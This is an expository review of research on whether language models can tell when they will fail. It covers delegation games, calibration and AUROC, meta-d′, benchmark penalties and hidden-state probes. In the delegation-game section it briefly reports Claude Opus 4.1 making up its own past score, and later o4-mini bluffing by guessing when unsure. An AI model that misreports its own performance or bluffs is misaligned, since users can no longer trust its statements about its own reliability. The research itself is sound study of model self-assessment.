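In the earlier example of 200 chemists, the model declined to answer about those with rare-looking names, regardless of what it knew. Let x be failure of the representation, y declining to answer, and z having a rare-looking name. Failure and declining have a correlation of 0.30, but rare-looking names have a correlation of 0.60 with failure and 0.50 with declining. The numerator of the formula is therefore 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. If failure and declining had a correlation of 0.45 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.22. With several controls, the researcher predicts x and y from all of them together, then correlates the parts of x and y that the controls don't predict.

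For each model in the game, Ackerman correlated being right at baseline with choosing to answer. Many models had a partial correlation reliably above zero, but few were above zero on all four question sets, and the highest for any of the 17 models on any set was about 0.3. Even at 0.3, being right at baseline accounts for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in choosing to answer that the controls left unexplained. Newer models generally did better.

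These figures are low partly because baseline correctness is a noisy label that includes lucky guesses. The models' internal signals may also have been poor. When Ackerman used the probability of the chosen answer as a confidence score, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.5 to 0.75. Even a model that used such a signal perfectly would delegate many questions it could have answered.

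He therefore also used a measure of the model's uncertainty at baseline, the entropy of its probabilities over the answer options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability, and 2 bits if four options are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy is about 0.24 bits. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

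The higher figure, 0.5, measures how closely the best model's choices followed its own uncertainty, while the 0.3 measures how closely choices followed actual errors. By the first measure, a model that is certain of a wrong answer and keeps the question has chosen well. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model to hand over the right questions therefore needs the 0.3.

The team scores were also modest. If a model delegates well, its team should score higher than either member alone, because each member answers the questions it is more likely to get right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most other teams scored substantially lower than their better member would have alone.

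To check for response competition, Ackerman tested a few models on a version where they first output only a decision to answer or delegate, then saw the question again if they chose to answer. The relationship with baseline entropy generally remained but was weaker, so competition between the options may explain part of the original result. Ackerman suggests that the awkward instructions could also have confused the models.

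Some models explained their choices when the prompt allowed more than a bare answer, and these explanations are a further reason for caution about self-reports. Claude Opus 4.1 tracked its teammate's score reasonably well but sometimes made up its own score. In one explanation it justified delegating by claiming to have got 22% of the earlier questions right, and in another it justified answering by claiming 64%.

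### Reluctance and misleading cues

A low score in a game like this doesn't necessarily mean low sensitivity, because the model may rarely delegate. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong and delegates only four questions, all from those 50. It may have ranked all 100 questions perfectly by how likely it was to fail, yet the correlation between failing and delegating is only 0.20. That is the highest possible correlation for a model that would fail 50 of 100 questions and delegates four.

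This happens in practice. Some of the models Ackerman tested were very hesitant to delegate even to a teammate who had got every question right, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Ackerman suspects that the training that gives chat models their manner is partly responsible. In a different setting, Barkan and colleagues similarly found that models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were so optimistic that the decisions were often poor.

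Delegating too many questions causes the same problem as delegating too few. An interim report on Ackerman's experiments, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, scored models by how much more accurate they were on the questions they kept than on the whole baseline test. Eight of 11 models improved on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual ones. Most of the others showed some sensitivity on the factual questions, but GPT-4o, for example, had kept too many of them, and two older Claude models had delegated too many. When the report instead correlated the choice to answer with being right at baseline, most models showed some sensitivity on every question set. The report treats this correlation as unaffected by a model's general readiness to answer, but the example of four delegations shows that sufficiently rare delegation does affect it.

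Cues about difficulty can have the opposite effect and make a model look sensitive when it isn't. In Ackerman's results, the cues together often predicted delegation at least as well as baseline correctness or entropy did. But nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those at baseline. A model that follows misleading cues can therefore look less sensitive than its internal signal would allow.

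Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much smaller role for cues. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and measured confidence as the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The added option could not take probability away from the answers when confidence was measured, although it could when the model made its choice in the second round.

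For GPT-4o, confidence in the first round was the best predictor of abstaining in the second. On a standardized scale, its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, of how easily a search could find relevant information, or of any feature of the question's meaning and wording. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The other three models in the analysis gave similar results.

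The two studies may have reached different results because they controlled for difficulty differently. Kumaran and colleagues measured it by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs. Ackerman asked models how hard the question would be for other people, which is closer to the impression of difficulty that a model might use as a shortcut. Kumaran and colleagues did not control for that impression, so it could have contributed to the confidence effect they found.

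GPT-4o's abstentions were also less useful than one might expect from the tenfold figure. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining only on the least confident answers should have removed far more of the errors. The similar results from other models come only from those that abstained often enough. The researchers left out a version of Llama 3.1 because it abstained just 4% of the time, which made its sensitivity hard to measure but doesn't show that it had none.

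Ackerman points out that developers could also have given some models a shortcut by training them on which types of question they tend to get wrong. He doubts this explains the whole result, because models from several companies succeeded and did as well on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, which is different from detecting that the answer is likely to be wrong. The model is given a question from the baseline test and told that its earlier answer was incorrect. It must then choose a different answer without seeing the earlier one. To do this reliably, it would have to work out what it would normally answer and avoid it.

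Models sometimes change their answers simply because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which said that the response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is the extra change as a share of the extra change that was possible:

lift = (game change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game has a lift of 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. Many models had a lift above zero, especially the newer and larger ones, but at best they changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

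A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, by picking options it considers implausible, or by becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for these on the multiple-choice sets, using models whose token probabilities were available. Random choice would give chance accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong, but nearly every model did better. A model picking implausible options would not favour the one it had ranked second at baseline. In the interim report, GPT-4o switched to its old second choice in 43.5% of changed answers on the science questions and 73.1% on the factual ones, compared with about a third expected by chance. Erratic answering should raise the entropy, which did rise for several models, including Grok 3. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets.

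The models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. This fits poorly with the idea that they simulate their answers as a person might, because someone who could foresee her answer clearly would find it easiest to avoid when she was sure of it. Success in this game didn't correlate with success in the Delegate Game, which suggests that anticipating an answer and assessing its reliability are separate abilities.

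### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either game on models released in 2026. Ackerman's (2026) poster for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, listed tracking new models as future work. The 0.3 and 0.5 therefore come from models that are now more than a year old.

The upward trend Ackerman found may not hold for current models. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, although Claude models did improve. They measured stated estimates rather than choices, so both findings could be right. Moran and Whiting included later models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also relied on the models' self-reports.

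## Scoring how well confidence separates success from failure

When a model delegates or abstains, a researcher learns only which side of some threshold the question fell on. Confidence scores give more detail, and researchers can summarize a set of them as a single number in several ways. The two main kinds of summary are measures of calibration and the AUROC, and the same answers can score well on one and badly on the other.

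### Two systems with 60 right answers

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width. For each bin she takes the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of answers that were right. She then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

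where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. System A always reports 60% confidence. System B reports 90% on every right answer and 70% on every wrong one. All of A's answers go into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its calibration error is 0. B has a gap of 0.10 on its right answers and 0.70 on its wrong ones, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34.

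A looks perfect and B looks poor, but only B is sensitive to its failures. A's confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, and anybody who knew its overall accuracy could have written "60%" beside every answer in advance. B's confidence is at the wrong level but always differs between successes and failures. The AUROC registers this. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and B's right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so its AUROC is 1. All of A's pairs are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. (B's signal still might not be private, since another model's confidence could rank the same questions equally well.)

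B is also easier to repair. A developer who noticed the pattern could replace 90% with 100% and 70% with 0%, which would remove the calibration error and leave the AUROC at 1. This kind of relabelling would not help A, because A gives every answer the same label.

Accuracy at a given rate of abstention is a measure closer to practical use. The researcher chooses what share of questions to drop, drops those with the lowest confidence, and measures accuracy on the rest.

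| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy with no abstentions | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy after dropping 20 questions | 60% on average | 75% |
| Accuracy after dropping 40 questions | 60% on average | 100% |

This measure gives a fair comparison only between systems of similar accuracy. A system that gets 95% of questions right and assigns confidence at random would still be about 95% accurate after dropping 20 questions, well above B's 75%.

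Real models usually fall between A and B. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence was too high. They also point out that, in research on people, apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy when some mistakes are worse than others.

Calibration error also depends on how answers are binned. With two bins split at 50%, all of B's answers would fall in the upper one. Their average confidence is 0.82 and their accuracy is 0.60, so the error would be 0.22 instead of 0.34. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a similar effect with GPT-5.2. For the same answers and stated confidence on one set of questions, its error was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

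### Drawing the AUROC curve

Counting pairs gives the right AUROC, but AUROC is named after a curve, and more refined measures start from that curve. Suppose System C also gets 60 of 100 questions right and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| 40 wrong answers | 8 | 16 | 16 |

If the researcher accepts only high-confidence answers, she accepts 60% of the right ones (the hit rate) and 20% of the wrong ones (the false-alarm rate). If she also accepts medium-confidence answers, the rates are 90% and 60%, and if she accepts everything, both are 100%. She plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold and joins the points with straight lines, starting from (0, 0). The area under the line is 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.38 = 0.74. Comparing pairs of one right and one wrong answer gives the same result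 if ties count as half. Dropping C's 22 low-confidence answers raises its accuracy from 60% to 69%, and keeping only the 44 high-confidence ones raises it to 82%.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) draws this curve for open factual questions. Its confidence score is the average log probability of the tokens in the answer, so a long answer doesn't score low just for having more tokens. The curve requires no assumption about how confidence is distributed.

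### Separating monitoring from skill

The AUROC tends to rise when a task gets easier, even if the system is no better at judging its own answers. To correct for this, psychologists use signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from the observer's tendency to favor one answer.

Suppose a model has to decide whether each name on a list of chemists is real or invented. The theory assumes that each name gives the model some amount of evidence, x, on a single scale. For invented names, x follows a bell curve. For real names, it follows another bell curve of the same width, centred higher. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The model answers "real" whenever x is above a cut-off called the criterion, c.

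Nobody can see x, but the researcher can work out both quantities from the answers. Let H be the share of real chemists the model calls real, and F the share of invented ones it calls real. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With H at 84% and F at 16%, d′ is about 2 and c is 0. If the model becomes readier to answer "real", H might rise to 93% and F to 31%. Then d′ is still about 2, but c is −0.5. The model is as good as before at telling the chemists apart and has only lowered its cut-off.

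An ideal observer would also base its confidence on x, and would be more confident the further x is from the criterion. The theory can therefore predict from d′ how confidence ratings should divide between right and wrong answers. For example, if an observer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, and gives a high rating whenever x is more than one standard deviation from the criterion, it will give high ratings to 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones.

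Now suppose the model, whose d′ is also 2, gives high ratings to 59% of its right answers but 36% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce that split if its d′ were only 1. This figure is the model's meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. In practice researchers fit it to all the rating levels at once, while keeping the criterion in the same relative position. The last step is to divide:

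M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1/2 = 0.5.

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information available for the answer, and a ratio below 1 means that some of it was lost. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) interprets a ratio above 1 as confidence carrying more information than expected, which could happen if the system gained information between answering and rating its confidence.

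The M-ratio separates monitoring from task skill by comparing the confidence ratings with the best possible ratings at that level of skill. An ideal observer monitors itself perfectly, so its M-ratio is always 1, but its AUROC still rises with d′. With an unbiased criterion, its AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1, 0.80 when d′ is 2 and 0.90 when d′ is 3. An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best possible on a task where d′ is 2, but well below the best possible when d′ is 3.

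### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied these measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The models also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. Each model saw 20,000 texts for the first task and about 10,000 for each of the others, one per conversation.

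| Model | Task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Deleted "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Deleted "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
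| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Deleted "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All nine ratios are reliably below 1. GPT-5's ratios for the three tasks don't differ significantly, so its much higher AUROC on positive and negative texts than on speech and writing mostly reflects how hard the tasks were rather than better monitoring. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on positive and negative texts than Mistral has on speech and writing, but a lower ratio.

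Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Mistral's ratio on the deleted "the" is a respectable 0.69, but with an AUROC of 0.55 its ratings would hardly help an editor decide which sentences to check. The AUROC is low partly because Mistral's d′ was low, so there was little information to use. The models also left parts of the rating scale unused on this task, and when most answers have the same rating, most pairs are ties and the AUROC stays near 0.5. The AUROC is therefore more useful to the editor, while the ratio helps show whether Mistral fails to use information it has. Some researchers dispute that the ratio is fully independent of skill and of a general tendency towards high or low ratings, but Servajean and Servajean cite a recent comparison of measures that still recommends it as the default.

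They needed tens of thousands of trials. A smaller study, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), gave 20 models 524 items and, on most of them, asked whether the model wanted to keep or withdraw its answer. The score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. The models' ranking by this score was roughly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th on accuracy and second on this score.

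Accurate models make few mistakes, so their scores depend on very few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average, 39 percentage points over five tasks, but nearly half of that came from a score of 93 on one task. It got 86 of that task's 88 items right (97.7%), and it must have withdrawn both wrong answers and six of the right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its score on the task would have dropped by 50 points.

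### Open-ended answers

The derivation of d′ assumes two kinds of case, two possible answers, and a single scale of evidence on which the two kinds of case form bell curves of equal width. None of these assumptions clearly holds when the question is where a chemist was born. The answer could be any of thousands of towns, so there is no pair of categories from which to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

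Researchers sometimes work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories. But these are outcomes of the model's answer, not kinds of question that it has to tell apart. A single bell curve may also describe wrong answers badly, because they include both uncertain guesses and confident errors about facts the model has, as Simhi and colleagues found.

Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence that models gave to right and wrong answers, so the ratio of the two doesn't compare monitoring with an independent measure of skill. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.92 in their study therefore can't be compared with GPT-5's 0.83 to 0.87 in the table above. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* reports that the ratio varied substantially between subject areas within each of four models, but the questions were open-ended ones from TriviaQA, so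 some of the variation may come from the failed assumptions.

One alternative is to report AUROC together with accuracy, and to compare systems only when their accuracy is similar. Another is to offer the model two towns and ask which is the birthplace. Servajean and Servajean consider the assumption of equal widths easier to defend in this format. But the format tests recognition, and Calderon and colleagues found that a model can recognize a fact it fails to produce.

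### Risk and rating scales

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models take account of risk. They repeated the three tasks without confidence ratings and, in some runs, warned the model that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A model that responds sensibly should require more evidence before giving that answer, which would shift c.

GPT-5 shifted its criterion in the right direction on every task. For the deleted "the", its criterion was −0.03 with no warning, −1.43 when the prompt included a warning that one answer was risky, and 0.77 when the warning was about the other answer. The other two models mostly shifted in the right direction too, but DeepSeek did not respond to one of the two warnings about the deleted "the", and Mistral did not respond to one of those about speech and writing.

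A model could also avoid the risky answer by switching some of its answers at random. That would lower d′, because the model would switch clear cases as often as doubtful ones. In 23 of 27 comparisons d′ showed no clear change, so the models probably switched mainly the doubtful cases. This is evidence that uncertainty affects their answers, and it doesn't rely on the models stating their confidence.

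The rating scale can also matter. Dai and Wang asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

Every model's M-ratio was higher on a 0 to 20 scale, although the questions were the same and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. On a 60 to 100 scale, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69 because it kept giving ratings near the top instead of using the whole range. On an unusual 3 to 38 scale, one model put 21% of its ratings well outside the limits.

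Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers partly because these are common in training text. In two of the models, multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability among the leading candidate tokens on the 0–100 scale, but less than 70% on the 0–20 scale. Their method may account for some of the difference between scales, because it counts ratings above a fixed fraction of the range, such as 0.9, as high confidence. On a scale from 0 to 5 only a 5 qualifies, while on a scale from 0 to 100 anything from 91 up does. Even so, the scale is clearly part of the response B, and a researcher should report it with the score.

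### Penalties for wrong answers

Calibration error and the AUROC describe confidence, but a model that can abstain also has to decide how much confidence is enough. The right threshold depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

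p > λ / (1 + λ).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9.

Many benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes OpenAI's argument that such tests encourage models to bluff. In OpenAI's example, o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model on factual questions, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

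A penalty makes the level of confidence matter again. Suppose Systems A and B from the beginning of this section treat their confidence as their actual chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. Their confidence levels of 60%, 70% and 90% are all above it, so both systems answer everything and score 60 − 40 = 20 points, and B's perfect ranking gives it no advantage. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%, so A declines everything and scores 0, while B answers only the questions it gets right and scores 60.

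The threshold also affects what a researcher can conclude from a model's choices. In one of Cacioli's tasks, a right answer earned full credit, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a quarter. The model could also ask for a hint and earn at most half credit. Answering directly is therefore best whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to regulate its behaviour. But its score of 0.91 implies it was right about nine times in ten, so answering nearly everything was close to the best policy, unless it could pick out the few questions it would get wrong.

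The most recent large set of results comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual benchmark that the AI testing company Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the best confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, which suggests that models have not gained much from seeing the public ones in training.

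Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but it is not the leader. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. The approximate figures below for Gemini 4 Carbon are calculated from its hallucination rate of 11% and its net score. The last column scores the same answers with a heavier penalty.

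| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The last column shows how much a ranking can depend on the penalty for a mistake. It doesn't predict how the models would score if their instructions mentioned a penalty of 3, because Fable 5.1 might then decline more often.

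Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 reflects gaps in its knowledge much more than false statements. Of the 46 points it missed, about 37 were for questions it declined or only partly answered, and only about nine were for wrong answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable.

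The hallucination rate isn't a measure of sensitivity either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. A researcher would need a baseline test like the one in the Delegate Game to find out whether a model declines the right questions. Gemini 4 Carbon declined 37% of the questions, and the published scores don't show whether it would have got nearly all of them wrong or gave up many right answers to avoid a few mistakes.

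## Training a probe to predict failure from internal activity

The confidence scores considered so far all come from a model's output. A probe instead computes its score from the hidden state, the network's internal numbers, so it can detect signs of likely failure that never affect the answer. Companies seldom give outsiders access to these numbers in their commercial models, so most published results concern open models, usually small ones.

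### Building and testing a probe

To train a probe that predicts whether a model will give a chemist's correct birthplace, a researcher needs questions about a few hundred chemists. The model has to get a fair number right and a fair number wrong, since the probe learns from the contrast. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, chose question sets of medium difficulty for this reason. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses would count as right answers. Their probe already worked well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with the full 48,540.

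She then labels each chemist 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. How she defines success can change the result considerably. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics problems with two kinds of label. The first recorded whether the model was right when it always picked the most probable next token, and the second whether the most common of five sampled answers was right. For a small model specialized in mathematics, the AUROC was 0.84 with the first label and 0.76 with the second. For a general model of the same size, it was 0.68 with the first and 0.85 with the second.

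The probe reads one hidden state per question, so the researcher also has to choose a token and a layer. The hidden state at the last token of the chemist's name can reflect what the model has retrieved about the person, but nothing that comes later in the question. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole question, and the one at the last token of the answer can reflect the answer as well. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, reads hidden states before the answer to test whether the model already has a signal that it may be about to go wrong, and after the answer to test whether the finished text leaves such a signal. A system that is meant to decline before writing anything can use only the first reading.

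Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes did poorly on early layers and that performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It computes the weighted total described earlier and turns it into a probability of success:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

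Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has two, h = (2, −1), and the fitted values are w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives the model a 73% chance of naming the right town. To fit w and b, a computer looks for the values that minimize

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of question i and N is the number of questions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to predict whether sentences are grammatical. The sum is small when the probe gave a high probability to what actually happened. The question in the example would add 0.31 to it if the model answered correctly and 1.31 if it didn't. The last term penalizes large weights, and α sets how heavily.

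The penalty matters because a probe has so many weights. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used about 355 programming tasks for training in each run, and each hidden state contained 2,560 numbers. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled, so a good score on the training tasks is not evidence of a signal.

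The researcher has to test the probe on questions used neither to train it nor to choose the layer. Brzezinka measured how much picking the best layer can inflate a result. Brzezinka shuffled the labels on 42 famous and 42 invented names to remove any real signal, and the best layer still reached an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74 in one shuffle out of twenty.

Di Cicco avoided this problem by using only the training tasks to choose the layer. The probe read the hidden state of a small Qwen model at the end of each programming problem, before the model had written any code. It predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, whether the code would pass its tests. But problem length alone predicted this with an AUROC of 0.66, so the probe might have been reading length. Di Cicco estimated how each number in the hidden state varied with length, subtracted that part and refitted the probe. The AUROC fell only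 to 0.84. Length therefore explains little of the result, although a problem can look difficult in many other ways.

### From retrained models to frozen ones

In the best-known early attempt, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters and trained it to give P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the training target. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.62, rising to 0.75 when they also trained on arithmetic, code and text completion.

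P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article. A little of the signal was specific to the model, since each of two models gave scores 5 to 7 points higher to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could. But Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole network along with the new output, so their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, not that the prediction was already present in its hidden states.

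In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe, KEEN, without changing the model. KEEN takes as input the hidden state at the end of an entity's name in a neutral sentence, averaged over three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. It predicts what share of common questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. Across six models, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for views of the entity's Wikipedia page.

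KEEN comes closer than most machine studies to Shea's assessment of a whole concept, because its score covers everything the model might generate about an entity. But the score is coarse, and might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly without indicating which ones it will get wrong.

Gottesman and Geva then gave Llama 2 7B extra training on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. On average, the model's accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 and the entity's KEEN score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. One explanation they offer is that the information was still in the hidden states but the model could no longer retrieve it, which would make KEEN a better measure of what a model has stored than of what it will output.

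Later studies mostly returned to single questions, kept the model frozen, and tested whether a probe trained on one subject works on another.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question and then let the model answer. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state for questions the model got right, μ₁, and for those it got wrong, μ₀, and uses the direction from one to the other:

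w = μ₁ − μ₀, score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. There are no weights to tune, so a good result means that a single direction in the hidden state goes some way towards separating success from failure.

They computed this direction from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on the same questions, using only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

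| Test questions | Probe on the hidden state | Predictor using only the text |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia (training subject) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

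On trivia, the text predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models, so an observer with the questions and a record of past results could have predicted failure at least as well. The probe did better when the subject changed. On the four question sets from birth years to medals, it had a higher AUROC than both the text predictor and the models' stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons.

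They conclude that the hidden state contains a signal about the model's own competence that is absent from the question's text. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the text predictor may have failed by learning patterns specific to trivia, and one trained on more subjects might have done better.

The classifier failed on GSM8K because the direction computed from trivia did not transfer. A classifier based on a direction computed from GSM8K itself was right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the one from trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained probes on mathematics, reached AUROCs of around 0.8 for several models. Predicting success at mathematics therefore seems to require a different direction from predicting success at trivia.

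*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly had quite different directions and transferred only when their directions were similar. Transfer can also depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe for true and false arithmetic statements transferred weakly to factual ones. When the prompt told the model to assess truth, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the factual statements, but transfer to harder tasks still failed.

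Reading the hidden state before the answer also works less well for models that reason at length. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. With more reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because success depends on steps the model has not yet taken. A small neural network used as a probe reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the hidden state still contained some information about success that the linear probe missed.

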